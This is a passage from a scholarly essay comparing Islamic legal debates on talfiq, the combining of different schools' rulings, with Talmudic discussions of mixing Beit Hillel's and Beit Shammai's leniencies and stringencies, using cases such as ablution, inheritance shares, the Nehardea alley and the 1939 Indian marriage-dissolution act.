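The narrower rule therefore depends on which shared implications count as rulings of law. In the marriage example, the equality of father and grandfather counts because the law puts the grandfather in the father's place when the father is absent. Sezer reports that in the ablution case, jurists who apply the narrower rule look at the individual rulings and not at the ablution as a whole. An opponent could reply that "this man's ablution is void" is also a ruling, which both muftis would give if he asked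 them, and this would turn the dispute about third views into the dispute about asking every mufti.

### Ibn Sirin and the mother's share

An old inheritance dispute is a useful test of the third-view rule. Someone dies leaving a spouse, a mother and a father, but no children or siblings. The mother is entitled to a third, but the Prophet's Companions disagreed about what it was a third of. Most gave her a third of what remained after the spouse's share. Ibn Abbas, the Prophet's cousin, gave her a third of the whole estate. The father takes the rest under both views.

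| Survivors | Majority of Companions | Ibn Abbas |
|---|---|---|
| Wife, mother, father | Wife 1/4, mother 1/4, father 1/2 | Wife 1/4, mother 1/3, father 5/12 |
| Husband, mother, father | Husband 1/2, mother 1/6, father 1/3 | Husband 1/2, mother 1/3, father 1/6 |

Later jurists report that Ibn Sirin, a scholar of Basra who died in 729, followed Ibn Abbas when the surviving spouse was a wife and the majority when it was a husband. The example tests the rule equally well even if the view was someone else's.

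The fractions suggest a reason for treating the two cases differently. Ibn Abbas's rule gives the mother twice the father's share when the surviving spouse is a husband, but less than the father's share when the surviving spouse is a wife. Anyone who thought that the mother should not receive more than the father could therefore reject the rule in the husband's case and accept it in the wife's.

Under the original rule against third views, Ibn Sirin was wrong, because the Companions had only two positions and he took neither. Under Sadr al-Shari'a's version, he was probably entitled to his view. In each case, he gave the mother a share that some Companions had also given her. He denied only one point they shared, that the mother's third should have the same base in both cases. That point is hard to call a ruling of law, since inheritance law already treats widows and widowers differently,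 giving a husband twice a wife's share.

Ibn Sirin's view also shows that the two main arguments against talfiq rule out different things. His doctrine is new, but no estate has both a widow and a widower, so every division under his rule is one that either Ibn Abbas or the majority would have approved in full. By contrast, the lenient ablution passes Sadr al-Shari'a's test, at least as Sezer applies it, but neither of the muftis the man relied on would approve it.

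### Can a layperson hold a third view?

Supporters of talfiq also object that the third-view rule governs which doctrines jurists may teach, and a man who washes, bleeds, touches his wife and prays is not teaching a doctrine. Jamaludin and Buang report the opponents' reply that if even a jurist can't introduce a third view, a layperson certainly can't.

That reply would work if the man were claiming that neither event breaks ablution. But he may have no opinion about that and believe only that he could rely on what each of two muftis told him. Sadr al-Shari'a's rule forbids contradicting what scholars agree on, and an ignorant man does not do that by praying. Opponents can still say that his prayer is void because no jurist would approve it, but that is al-Nabulsi's argument, and the third-view rule adds nothing to it.

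Al-Sarakhsi's views fit this distinction. He rejected third views outright, yet Salimi Pour and colleagues list him among the jurists who let followers look for the easiest opinion on each question. He could consistently reject new doctrines while letting ordinary people choose among existing ones.

A mufti or legislator who publishes a combined ruling is stating a doctrine for others to follow, so he can't use the layperson's excuse. He has to show that his ruling is an acceptable third view.

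Some late Hanafi and Shafi'i writers skipped these steps and claimed a direct consensus against talfiq. Salimi Pour and colleagues reply that there was no consensus, because jurists openly disagreed about it. Jamaludin and Buang say that defenders of the claim largely concede this. The defenders now say that "consensus" meant the agreement of most jurists, or that the dissenting opinions were too weak to count. Neither argument would normally prove that something is forbidden.

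### What did the first Muslims do?

Supporters of talfiq often argue from history. The Qur'an tells people to ask those who know (21:7), without limiting them to one person. Early Muslims asked whichever Companion was available. Jamaludin and Buang's review cites a modern supporter, Sa'd al-Anzi, who claims that no scholar criticised talfiq until the end of the fourth Islamic century, around 1009.

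Opponents cite the same period, arguing that the Prophet and his Companions knew nothing of talfiq, so later Muslims should not practise it. Salimi Pour and colleagues answer that people did not need it in the Prophet's lifetime, because they could ask him. After his death, the Companions answered whoever came to them and did not forbid the questioner to follow someone else's opinion.

This answer explains why early Muslims had no doctrine of talfiq, but it doesn't show that they practised it. According to Jamaludin and Buang's summary of *Cut and Paste in Legal Rules* (2002), Krawietz, an Islamicist who studied the debate among Hanbali jurists, leaned towards permitting talfiq because no text from the Qur'an or the Prophet's example forbids it. But she questioned whether early Muslims had practised it in a way that supporters could use as proof.

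Her doubt seems justified. Consulting one Companion about fasting and another about alms is takhayyur, which al-Nabulsi allowed. To establish a precedent for talfiq, supporters need a case in which a jurist knowingly accepted a single act that combined incompatible opinions.

Sezer offers several candidates. In the best known, Abu Yusuf, a leading student of Abu Hanifa, bathed at a bathhouse and then led the Friday prayer. Afterwards someone told him the water tank had contained a dead mouse. Abu Yusuf said he would follow the view of "our brothers" in Medina, who held that water above a certain volume does not become impure. This is close to al-Nabulsi's example of a man who washes by Hanafi rules in water that only another school considers clean. Salimi Pour and colleagues tell a similar story about al-Shafi'i, who at one time taught that cut hair was impure. After having his head shaved,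 he prayed with hair on his clothes. When someone asked him why, he said that in difficulty he acted on the opinion of the people of Iraq.

Both stories show great jurists borrowing an opinion when they needed it. They also cast doubt on Rasheed's claim that a jurist must act on his own conclusions. But neither story is clearly an example of talfiq. Abu Yusuf may have washed in a way that satisfied all the Medinan conditions, and al-Shafi'i may have prayed in a way that satisfied all the Iraqi ones. In that case, each man followed another authority for the whole act.

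Taqi Usmani argues, in a chapter that the AhleSunnah Library has posted in translation, that even a clear precedent might not justify the practice today. Before the schools wrote down their doctrines, a questioner could hardly know in advance what a scholar would say, so he had little chance to pick the answer he wanted. Once the opinions were in books and everyone knew them, free choice would let people follow their desires. This is a good argument against using early practice to defend concession-hunting, but it is weaker against someone who asks two muftis in good faith and combines their answers without realising it, since his situation is much like that of the early Muslims.

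### Wine, marriage and the limits of permission

The Hanbali jurist Mar'i al-Karmi (d. 1624) wrote a fatwa permitting talfiq, and al-Saffarini wrote his treatise to refute it. Accounts of al-Karmi's position vary. Salimi Pour and colleagues cite al-Karmi's treatise in one place as allowing talfiq only in cases of necessity, but elsewhere group him with those who permit it unconditionally. Later Hanbalis quote him as permitting it when it happens by chance, especially among ordinary people, but condemning anyone who sets out to collect concessions. This middle position fits best with the rest of the debate because it protects people who mix schools by accident without giving anyone a method for avoiding the law.

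Al-Saffarini held that whatever leads to something forbidden is itself forbidden, and he argued that talfiq leads to fornication and wine. His example of fornication was a marriage without a guardian or witnesses. Jamaludin and Buang report the objection that jurists do not treat such a couple as fornicators. If they did, they would deny the woman her dower and say that any child had no legal father. Instead, they treat the marriage as a doubtful contract, which is still forbidden and which a judge can punish. Al-Saffarini's defenders reply that the marriage is therefore still an example of talfiq leading to something forbidden.

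The exchange is partly circular, because the marriage is forbidden only if the couple may not combine the two leniencies. If they may combine them, the contract is valid and al-Saffarini needs a different example. Still, someone who is sure that a secret marriage without a guardian is wrong can reasonably treat the example as evidence against unrestricted talfiq.

The wine example comes from a poem attributed to Abu Nuwas. Abu Hanifa permitted nabidh, a drink made from dates, and al-Shafi'i said nabidh and wine were the same. From these two opinions, the poet concluded that wine was permitted. Salimi Pour and colleagues point out that al-Shafi'i meant the two drinks were equally forbidden, and that Abu Hanifa permitted nabidh only if it did not intoxicate.

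The poem differs from the ablution case, where the man who bled relied on rulings that two schools give. Abu Nuwas took one premise from each jurist and derived a new ruling, that wine is lawful. That ruling fails Sadr al-Shari'a's test because both jurists agreed that wine was forbidden. Supporters of talfiq can reject the poet's conclusion without changing their position on ablution.

Muhammad Sa'id al-Bani (d. 1933) wrote a book-length defence of talfiq. According to Jamaludin and Buang's review, he believed that Muslims had practised it from the Prophet's time to that of the founders of the schools. He thought that forbidding it in effect denied people the ease that taqlid was supposed to offer. But he ruled out using talfiq to hunt for easy opinions or make a game of religion. In general, he considered a combination forbidden if it undermined the foundations and purposes of the law,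 and desirable if it strengthened them.

Al-Bani's test depends on the consequences of the act rather than on the muftis' objections. It works well for the standard marriage example, because witnesses and guardians protect the parties, and a marriage without either undermines that protection. It is much less helpful with ablution, because it is hard to say whether praying after both bleeding and touching one's wife strengthens or undermines the purposes of the law. Two jurists who accepted the test could easily disagree.

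Opponents of al-Bani often object to the argument from ease because every religious duty, including prayer and fasting, is a burden to some extent. If hardship were enough to justify taking the easier opinion, they argue, it would eventually remove the duties altogether. This is a strong objection to allowing talfiq without conditions, but a weaker one to al-Bani's position, because he set conditions.

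The authorities on each side are hard to count. The nineteenth-century writer al-Hilwani said that the Hanafi, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools all officially forbade talfiq. The Maliki al-Dusuqi said that the Egyptian branch of his own school opposed talfiq, while the North African branch favoured it. Both sides claimed the Hanafi theorist Ibn al-Humam (d. 1457). The Meccan jurist Ibn Mulla Farrukh cited him in support of talfiq, and al-Nabulsi replied that Ibn al-Humam had rejected it. Jamaludin and Buang list Ibn Daqiq al-Id among the opponents, while Tahir reports that he allowed a combination if some other school accepted it. Both accounts can be right if he forbade only the combinations that no school accepted.

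Jamaludin and Buang conclude that the arguments on both sides are strong but have weaknesses. They recommend talfiq only as a last resort, when no single school offers an adequate solution to a hardship the community faces.

### The Fiqh Academy's compromise

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy reached a similar compromise in Brunei in June 1993. It forbids talfiq in five cases, which draw on most of the arguments above.

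The Academy's ban on combinations that no qualified jurist approves is the version of al-Nabulsi's argument that considers every school. It therefore doesn't rule out a combination that some qualified jurist accepts, even if the follower never consulted that jurist. This puts the Academy closer to Ibn Daqiq al-Id than to al-Qarafi on Tahir's example of the unrubbed limbs.

The Academy also protects the implications of a consensus. This could matter a great deal because much of the third-view dispute depends on which implications count, but the resolution doesn't explain how to choose them. Its rule against taking concessions out of mere desire reflects the worry that al-Bani and his opponents shared.

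Forbidding the two remaining cases, overturning a judge's ruling and undoing a completed act, protects decisions that people have already relied on. Tahir gives an example of the second. A man follows Abu Hanifa's opinion and marries a woman without her guardian. He later divorces her three times, which normally prevents him from marrying her again straight away. He then switches to al-Shafi'i's view that a marriage without a guardian is void, and argues that the divorces therefore had no effect and he can marry her now. Tahir objects that the man adopts the second opinion while the effects of the first are still in force.

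These exclusions leave the Academy's permission fairly narrow. Someone who needs relief may borrow from more than one school if at least one qualified jurist would accept the resulting act, but the marriage used as the stock example remains forbidden.

For public matters, the resolution requires a benefit that Islamic law recognises and a collective decision by competent and pious scholars. Treating these matters separately is sensible because a public rule affects people who never chose to rely on the more lenient opinion.

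### A statute that combined schools

*Ahmed Fekry Ibrahim*, a fellowship page from the American Research Center in Egypt (ARCE), describes the common belief that talfiq became lawful only in the nineteenth century, when legislators began drawing on all four schools. Ibrahim set out to learn whether Muslims in eighteenth-century Cairo had already accepted and practised it. The page uses "talfiq" for any departure from one's own school, including what jurists usually call takhayyur. Al-Anzi found that some Arab legislators also used the opinions of early jurists outside the four schools, such as al-Awza'i and Sufyan al-Thawri.

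The Dissolution of Muslim Marriages Act, which the legislature of British India passed in 1939, is a well-documented example. Most Muslims there were Hanafis, and Hanafi law gave a wife very few ways to leave her husband. The bill's statement of reasons said that Hanafi jurists allowed using another school's law when their own caused hardship. It relied on a work by the Hanafi scholar Ashraf Ali Thanawi, who had collected rulings from Maliki muftis.

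| Ground on which a wife can seek dissolution | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Her husband has been missing for four years | Maliki |
| He has failed to maintain her for two years | Maliki ground; the Act sets the period |
| He treats her with cruelty | Maliki rule on harm |
| He is impotent | Hanafi |
| Her family married her off as a child and she rejected the marriage on growing up | Hanafi; the Act extends it to marriages arranged by her father |

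Individually, most of these are examples of takhayyur. The combination arises when courts apply the Act alongside the rest of the law. Suppose a Hanafi woman contracts her own marriage without a guardian and later asks a court to dissolve it for her husband's cruelty. Under traditional Hanafi law, the marriage is valid but cruelty doesn't entitle her to a dissolution. Under Maliki law, cruelty would entitle her to one, but her marriage was never valid without a guardian. Neither a traditional Hanafi mufti nor a Maliki one would say that she had a valid marriage that the court could dissolve for cruelty.

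Thanawi had tried to avoid this kind of problem by borrowing the Maliki conditions together with the Maliki grounds. He required a Muslim judge or, if there wasn't one, a panel of upright Muslims. The Act let ordinary civil courts hear the cases, and their judges did not have to be Muslim, so the wife received the Maliki grounds without a condition that Thanawi considered essential.

Some jurists think legislation changes the question. According to Jamaludin and Buang, Nasir al-Mayman saw no objection to codes that combine schools and regarded them as a new way of writing law for judges. Seyyid Bey said the arguments about talfiq apply only where the state has not enacted a rule, because people may not depart from a law that a ruler with public authority has laid down. On his view, a citizen under such a code need not find a mufti who accepts the combination, since the ruler has already approved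 it as a whole. It is much less clear that this would cover the 1939 Act, because a colonial legislature approved it.

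## What does the Talmud object to in mixed leniencies and mixed stringencies?

In tractate Eruvin, the rabbis discuss combining different authorities' rulings because of an alley in Nehardea, a town in Babylonia. Observant Jews do not carry things through public streets on the Sabbath. Residents of an alley can make carrying there permissible by marking its entrance with a post at the side or a beam across the top, but an alley that opens onto public streets at both ends needs more. The Nehardea alley had a bend, and its residents combined two rabbis' stringencies to decide what it needed.

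### The alley in Nehardea

Rav and Shmuel, the leading Babylonian teachers of the early third century, disagreed on two points about alleys. According to Hadran's *Eruvin 6*, a bilingual text from an organisation that promotes Talmud study among women, Rav treated a bent alley as open at both ends, and Shmuel treated it as closed at one. They also disagreed about what an alley open at both ends needs. An unnamed early teacher required only the outline of a doorway at one end and a post or beam at the other. Another, Hananya, reported that Beit Hillel required a real door in place of the outline. Rav followed the unnamed teacher and Shmuel followed Hananya, though Shmuel did not require people to lock the door.

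| Question | Rav | Shmuel | The residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a bent alley count as open at both ends? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does an alley open at both ends need a real door? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a bent alley need a real door? | No | No | Yes |

The residents combined Rav's stringency about bends with Shmuel's about doors and concluded that their alley needed real doors, which neither rabbi would have required. Isaac Alfasi, an eleventh-century codifier, suggested that they did this because the law followed Rav in this case, but Nehardea was Shmuel's home town and its people wanted to honour his opinion as well.

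The residents had no authority for the ruling that a bent alley needs doors, though the doors themselves did no harm. Someone who carries in an alley with real doors presumably satisfies both rabbis, like the man who washes both after bleeding and after touching his wife.

### The teaching about the two houses

The Talmud quotes an early teaching that the law always follows Beit Hillel, but that anyone who wishes may follow either Beit Shammai or Beit Hillel. The teaching calls a person who takes the leniencies of both houses wicked, and applies Ecclesiastes 2:14, "The fool walks in darkness", to a person who takes the stringencies of both. It says a person should follow one house in both its leniencies and its stringencies.

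Suppose the houses disagree on two questions, and each house is the lenient one on one question. Of the four possible combinations of answers, two follow a single house, and the other two are all-lenient and all-strict, so the teaching condemns every mixture. With a third disputed question, there are eight combinations. Two follow a single house, one is all-lenient, and one is all-strict. The charges of wickedness and folly don't cover the other four mixtures, but the instruction to follow one house throughout excludes them too.

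The editors notice that the teaching seems to contradict itself. If the law always follows Beit Hillel, nobody should be free to choose Beit Shammai. They offer three solutions:

- The freedom to choose dates from before the heavenly voice ruled for Beit Hillel, and the statement that the law follows Beit Hillel dates from afterwards.
- Both statements date from after the voice, but the freedom to choose is the opinion of Rabbi Yehoshua, who did not let heavenly voices decide the law.
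- The teaching is about other disputes. Wherever two rabbis disagree in the way the two houses did, people should follow one of them in both his leniencies and his stringencies.

Under the first solution, people can no longer choose between the houses, and following Beit Shammai throughout is no better than mixing. Under the third, the teaching still applies to disputes that nobody has settled. Rashba, a thirteenth-century Spanish authority, read the teaching this way but narrowed it. According to dafyomi.co.il's *Following Contradictory Opinions*, a digest of Talmudic passages and later rulings, he thought people could choose between two rabbis only if the law was undecided and each rabbi was lenient on one point and strict on another. If one rabbi is simply stricter, people should follow the greater scholar. If the two are equally great, they should follow the strict view on biblical law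 and the lenient view on rabbinic law.

Rashba's conditions explain why the teaching is concerned with pairs of rulings. When two rabbis disagree on a single point, one lenient and the other strict, nobody can mix their rulings. The problem arises only when each rabbi is lenient on one point and strict on another, and a person could adopt both leniencies and neither stringency.

### Two defences

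None of the three solutions helps the residents of Nehardea, and the editors return to their case, remarking that "in any case, it is difficult". Hadran's *Eruvin 7* contains two defences.

Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak argued that the residents had followed Rav on both points. Rav Huna had reported that Rav considered the outline of a doorway legally sufficient but did not want teachers to rule that way in public. If so, the requirement of a real door also came from Rav, as the ruling he wanted teachers to give the public. But Rav Adda bar Ahava had reported that Rav was happy for teachers to rule leniently, so anyone who believed Rav Adda needed another explanation.

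The Talmud has a similar case about a slaughtered animal, which dafyomi.co.il summarises. The slaughterer started cutting at the top of the gullet and finished in the gullet proper. Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, forbade the meat by combining two stringencies. He took Shmuel's rule that the top of the gullet is not a valid place for slaughter, and Rav's rule that even a small cut there makes an animal forbidden. But Rav accepted the top of the gullet as a valid place, and Shmuel thought a cut there mattered only if it severed most of that part. A colleague quoted the teaching about the two houses against Rava. Rav Tavos replied that Rava had followed Rav throughout, because Rav's real view was that the top of the gullet was not a valid place.

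Rav Nahman and Rav Tavos both accept that mixing is wrong, but each revises the view attributed to Rav to argue that no mixing took place. The revisions may be accurate, but they are also very convenient. They show at least that a set of rulings can look like a mixture of different authorities' views to someone who knows only those authorities' best-known rulings, even though one authority held all of them.

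Rav Sheizvi defended the residents by saying that people must avoid combining two authorities' stringencies only when the stringencies contradict each other. The residents' stringencies are compatible because one is about what kind of alley a bent alley is, and the other is about what that kind of alley needs. A person can consistently believe both, even if neither Rav nor Shmuel did. In later Jewish law, relying on two incompatible positions at once is called *tartei de-satrei*, Aramaic for two things that contradict each other.

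My Jewish Learning's *Eruvin 7* interprets the passage as a demand for intellectual consistency. On this interpretation, the two houses had different world views, and someone who follows one of them must commit to it both when it is strict and when it is lenient. This fits the last line of the teaching well but fits Rav Sheizvi's view less well, because he allows people to take rulings from two authorities with different outlooks, as long as both rulings can be true.

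### A spine with one vertebra missing

Rav Sheizvi's example of a real contradiction is about when a human spine counts as deficient. A human corpse makes people and objects under the same roof ritually impure, and so does a complete spine or skull. A deficient spine makes people impure only if they touch or carry it. Beit Hillel count a spine as deficient if it lacks one vertebra, and Beit Shammai only if it lacks two.

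Shmuel added that the two houses disagree in the same way about animals. A deficient spine is one of the fatal defects that make an animal a *tereifa*, whose meat Jews may not eat even after proper slaughter. Each house's view about a single missing vertebra therefore has opposite effects on the two questions.

| One vertebra is missing | Beit Hillel | Beit Shammai |
|---|---|---|
| Is the spine deficient? | Yes | No |
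| May people eat the animal's meat? | No (stringency) | Yes (leniency) |
| Does the human spine make everything under its roof impure? | No (leniency) | Yes (stringency) |

A person who takes both stringencies contradicts himself. He refuses the meat, which makes sense only if one missing vertebra is a deficiency, but he also treats everything under the roof as impure, which makes sense only if one missing vertebra is not a deficiency. A person who takes both leniencies relies on the same two incompatible claims.

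The contradiction depends on Shmuel's claim that the standard for corpses also applies to animals. My Jewish Learning's *Chullin 52* notes that the rabbis often carried positions from one context to another. But in the tractate on slaughter, which Sefaria translates, Rav Oshaya objected that if Shmuel was right, the dispute about animals should be on the Mishnah's list of unusual disputes in which Beit Shammai are more lenient than Beit Hillel. He was told that the houses had originally argued about corpses, where Beit Shammai are stricter, and that no early source mentions the dispute about animals. So the pair of rulings in the table is partly Shmuel's reconstruction. Someone who thought the law had a separate reason for each standard could take both stringencies without contradicting himself.

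For the skull, the positions are reversed. Beit Shammai consider it deficient if it has a hole the size of a drill, while Beit Hillel require a larger loss, enough missing bone to kill a living person. All Daf's *Siman* gives Beit Shammai the larger measure for both spine and skull, but this is right only for the spine. If a skull has a drill-sized hole, Beit Shammai are the lenient house on impurity. To avoid contradictions, a person therefore has to know each house's view of the particular bone, not just which house is generally stricter.

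Rav Sheizvi's test also gives different results from the definitions of talfiq. The man who bled and then touched his wife relied on two leniencies that can both be true, so he would pass a test for contradiction, yet both schools reject his ablution. Someone who eats the meat on Beit Shammai's authority and ignores the impurity on Beit Hillel's does two separate things, each fully approved by one of the houses. That isn't talfiq on Rasheed's definition, even though the reasons for the two acts contradict each other.

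The ablution case also differs from the alley in that its new result comes from combining the leniencies, since a man must wash again if either bleeding or touching breaks ablution. In Nehardea the new result came from combining the stringencies, because an alley needs a real door only if it counts as open at both ends *and* such alleys need doors. Combining the leniencies there would produce nothing new. The residents would put a post or beam at each end of a bent alley, as Shmuel said, and the outline of a doorway at one end of a straight one, as Rav said.

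### Rashi on one reason with two consequences

Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator whose notes accompany most printed Talmuds, explained the teaching much as Rav Sheizvi did. Newman (2013), in *Eruvin 2*, reports that Rashi took it to be about a single argument that rests on a single reason and has two legal consequences, one lenient and one strict. In his view, someone who is strict about both consequences does not follow either reason through and does not know which is correct.

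According to dafyomi.co.il, Rashi also said that when two disputes do not depend on each other, a person who takes both leniencies is not wicked, and a person who takes both stringencies is not a fool. Such a person agrees with Beit Hillel about one matter and with Beit Shammai about the other. This is a large concession, since the teaching itself tells people to follow one house in everything, while Rashi in effect asks only that their reasons be consistent.

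It can be hard to tell whether two rulings share a reason. On a festival, Beit Hillel let cooks grind spices in the normal way but required a different tool for salt. Two rabbis gave different reasons for this. One said that every dish needs salt, so the cook should have ground it the day before. The other said that ground spices lose their flavour overnight, while ground salt does not.

The two explanations lead to different rulings in two cases. A cook who knew in advance which spices he would need must use a different method under the first explanation, but not under the second. Saffron keeps its flavour, so the second explanation requires a different method for it, while the first allows the normal method if the cook had not planned to use saffron.

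Ri, a twelfth-century French authority, was strict about both cases. He could have been consistent if he believed that an ingredient requires a different method whenever the cook could foresee needing it or it keeps its flavour, though his position may look like the fool's error because the two explanations compete to explain one rule. The *Lechem Mishneh*, a sixteenth-century commentary on Maimonides, takes both leniencies, on the grounds that the matter is small and the law rabbinic. That is also consistent if only an ingredient that meets both conditions, as salt does, requires a different method. No such compromise is possible for the spine, because a missing vertebra either makes it deficient or does not.

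### Rabbi Akiva's two tithes

Rav Mesharshiya objected to Rav Sheizvi with a story about Rabbi Akiva, who taught in the early second century. Akiva picked a citron on the first day of the month of Shevat and set aside two tithes from it that belong to different years.

Which tithe a farmer owed depended on the year in a seven-year cycle. In the first, second, fourth and fifth years, he set aside the second tithe, which he ate in Jerusalem. In the third and sixth years, he gave the poor man's tithe to the needy instead. For fruit trees, Beit Shammai started the new year on the first of Shevat and Beit Hillel on the fifteenth. According to Hadran's *Rosh Hashanah 14*, Akiva picked his citron on the first of Shevat, when a year of second tithe was changing to a year of poor man's tithe, and set aside both tithes. By Beit Shammai's date, the new year had begun that day and he owed the poor man's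 tithe. By Beit Hillel's date, the old year had two weeks left and he owed the second tithe.

Akiva seems to have acted as if the new year both had and had not begun, which is the kind of contradiction that Rav Sheizvi said people must avoid. The editors answer that Akiva wanted to follow Beit Hillel, not to satisfy both houses, but was unsure whether he had learned that Beit Hillel's date was the first of Shevat or the fifteenth.

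His conduct was consistent because he was unsure which of the two tithes he owed. He believed he owed exactly one, and he set aside both to include the right one. The fool who takes both stringencies about the spine has no such belief. He contradicts himself by counting one missing vertebra as a deficiency when he forbids the meat, but not when he avoids the spine as a source of impurity.

Rashi describes the fool as not knowing whom to rely on, but the teaching lets him end that doubt by choosing either house. Akiva's doubt was different because he had already chosen Beit Hillel and did not know which date they had given. Someone unsure whether Beit Hillel's number was one vertebra or two could refuse the meat and avoid the impurity for the same reason that Akiva gave two tithes.

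Rabbi Yosei bar Yehuda's version of the story makes this distinction less secure. He said that Akiva's two tithes concerned a dispute between Rabban Gamliel and Rabbi Eliezer, not the new year for trees. Rabban Gamliel thought that a citron belongs to the year it is picked, as a vegetable does, and Rabbi Eliezer thought that it belongs to the year the fruit forms, as other tree fruit does. Akiva's citron had formed in one tithing year, and he picked it in the next. Hadran's commentary explains that he did not know which of the two rabbis the law followed. If that is right, he knew both opinions and was unsure only which to act on, which is much closer to the fool's position. He can still say that he was trying to find out what the law was and had not yet succeeded. But that defense would let anyone who sincerely doubts which of two authorities is right take both stringencies, and only people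 who claim to accept both authorities would be fools.

### Wickedness and confusion

A person who takes both leniencies about the spine is as inconsistent as one who takes both stringencies, yet the teaching calls the first wicked and the second only a fool. The difference is that the lenient man has done wrong whichever house is right. If one missing vertebra is a deficiency, he has eaten forbidden meat, and if it isn't, he has ignored a real impurity. A man who follows one house throughout goes wrong only if that house is mistaken. Independent leniencies, such as those in the ablution case, don't make error certain in this way, because they might both be true.

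The strict man has broken no law. He has only given up meat that he could have eaten or guarded against an impurity that was not there. Newman asks why the teaching doesn't call him pious, and answers, following Rashi, that the man is strict because he has not worked out which reason is correct. Tosafot, a collection of medieval glosses, extend the charge of folly to someone who knows the correct ruling in each case and takes on the stringencies anyway. Needless strictness can also hurt other people. When a rabbi forbids an animal on grounds that he contradicts in his next ruling, its owner loses the meat.

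Because the two charges differ so much in seriousness, later authorities disagreed about whether Rav Sheizvi's limit also protects leniencies. He spoke only of stringencies because he was defending people who had been strict. Dafyomi.co.il reports that Radach, a later authority, allowed people to combine stringencies that do not contradict each other but never to combine two authorities' leniencies, in case someone called them wicked. Elijah Mizrachi, a rabbi in Constantinople around 1500, did combine leniencies. In a case about wine that a non-Jew had touched, he followed one leniency of Maimonides and one of Rashi, who forbade drinking such wine but not benefiting from it in other ways. He justified this by saying that the two leniencies did not contradict each other. The eighteenth-century *Pri Megadim* gives the same rule.

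Mizrachi's position follows more naturally from Rashi's explanation. If taking both leniencies is wicked because they contradict each other, there is no reason to call it wicked when they don't. Radach's rule is safer for anyone who can't tell whether two rulings share a reason, but it forbids some plainly harmless combinations. It would stop the people of Nehardea from following Shmuel's leniency about bent alleys and Rav's about straight ones, even though every alley would meet either Rav's or Shmuel's requirements in full.

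## How far must consistency reach, and does it depend on how the question is asked?

Rav Sheizvi held that the Talmud's objection applies only to rulings that contradict each other. That leaves open whether a person may follow one authority on Monday and that authority's opponent on Tuesday. The answer depends on the unit of consistency, meaning the stretch of conduct within which the rulings a person follows must agree. Jurists in both traditions disagree about whether that unit is one act, several linked acts, a day or a lifetime.

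### Ablution and the prayer that depends on it

Two Shafi'i jurists, Ibn Hajar al-Haytami and Ibn Ziyad of Yemen, disagreed about how far the ban on talfiq extends. Ibn Ziyad forbade talfiq only within one matter, such as ablution. Ibn Hajar also forbade it across linked matters, such as an ablution and the prayer that follows it. Both would reject the ablution of the man who bled and then touched his wife, because both rulings he borrowed are about ablution.

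Rasheed describes a case that Ibn Ziyad and Ibn Hajar decide differently. A man touches a woman he could marry and, relying on the Hanafis, does not repeat his ablution. He then prays by Shafi'i rules. Ibn Ziyad allows this because ablution and prayer are two matters, and the man has followed one school in each. Ibn Hajar says that someone who relies on the Hanafis for his ablution must also pray as a Hanafi.

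The disagreement matters most when the prayer breaks a Hanafi rule. If the prayer satisfies both schools, a Hanafi mufti would approve everything the man did. One of Ibn Ziyad's own fatwas describes a case where a Hanafi rule is broken. According to *Irsyad Usul al-Fiqh Series 61*, from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia, al-Malibari's sixteenth-century handbook *Fath al-Mu'in* cites this fatwa. In the fatwa, a man wipes only part of his head during ablution, in a way that Shafi'is accept and Hanafis do not. He then prays facing the general direction of the Kaaba in Mecca, which Hanafis allow, though Shafi'is require him to face the Kaaba itself.

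| | Hanafi ruling | Shafi'i ruling |
|---|---|---|
| His ablution | Invalid | Valid |
| The direction he faces | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| His prayer as a whole | Invalid, because of the ablution | Invalid, because of the direction |

Both schools would call the prayer invalid, but Ibn Ziyad ruled it valid because wiping the head and facing Mecca are different matters. Under Ibn Hajar's rule the prayer is void, because the man may use the Hanafi rule about direction only if Hanafis would accept his ablution.

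Some modern explanations make Ibn Ziyad's position sound less bold than this. Sedick's *Are the Conditions of Prayer Separate From the Prayer Itself?* discusses a person who follows the Hanafis on filth (such as how much of it the law excuses) and the Shafi'is on everything else in prayer. Sedick says neither school would declare the prayer invalid, because the person applies each school in its own domain. But if the clothes carry more filth than Shafi'is excuse, a Shafi'i applying his own rules would declare the prayer invalid, whichever school the person followed on filth. The Malaysian account of the fatwa is more plausible here. Ibn Ziyad can still say that no single matter fails in both schools, since Shafi'is accept the ablution and Hanafis accept the direction.

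Ibn Ziyad requires each matter to have some mufti's approval, while Ibn Hajar requires a single mufti to approve the whole chain. The argument that a follower should describe his entire act to each mufti cannot settle which of them is right. If the man describes only his ablution, the Shafi'i approves, and if he describes only the direction he faced, the Hanafi approves. If he describes the prayer together with the ablution, both disapprove. Using the argument against him therefore assumes that the ablution and the prayer are part of the same act.

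### Telling linked acts from separate ones

To apply Ibn Ziyad's rule, Sedick counts ablution, the removal of filth, and the remaining conditions and essential parts of prayer as separate matters because books of Islamic law treat them as distinct topics. This test is easy to use, but authors arrange their books partly for teaching, and they often divide topics more finely than Ibn Ziyad did. Many handbooks explain how to perform an ablution in one chapter and what breaks it in another. If separate chapters always meant separate matters, a person could combine two schools within a single ablution.

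The Egyptian scholar al-'Attar (d. 1835) rejected a combination of exactly that kind. *Pemikiran Ulama Muta'akhkhirin Berhubung Pengamalan Konsep Talfiq dalam Penyelesaian Hukum Syarak* (Jamaludin, Pauzi and colleagues, 2023) reports his example of a man who wipes only part of his hair, as Shafi'is allow, and then prays after touching a woman without desire, as Malikis allow. He rejected it because he considered the wiping and the touching parts of one ruling, presumably since both determine whether the man still has a valid ablution. On separate issues he let people follow different schools, even if they ended up collecting concessions.

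Another test is whether one act is a condition for the validity of the other. Patel, answering as a Hanafi, says that the entire prayer, from its preconditions to its end, is one act. In another answer, *Is This Considered Talfiq in One Case or Two Cases?*, Patel considers someone who cleans his clothes with soapy water, as Hanafis allow, and uses Maliki leniencies about incontinence. Patel calls this talfiq in *two* cases but still forbids it, because purification is a precondition of prayer and must be valid in the school whose dispensation the person uses. Showing that two matters are separate therefore helps only someone who also accepts Ibn Ziyad's rule.

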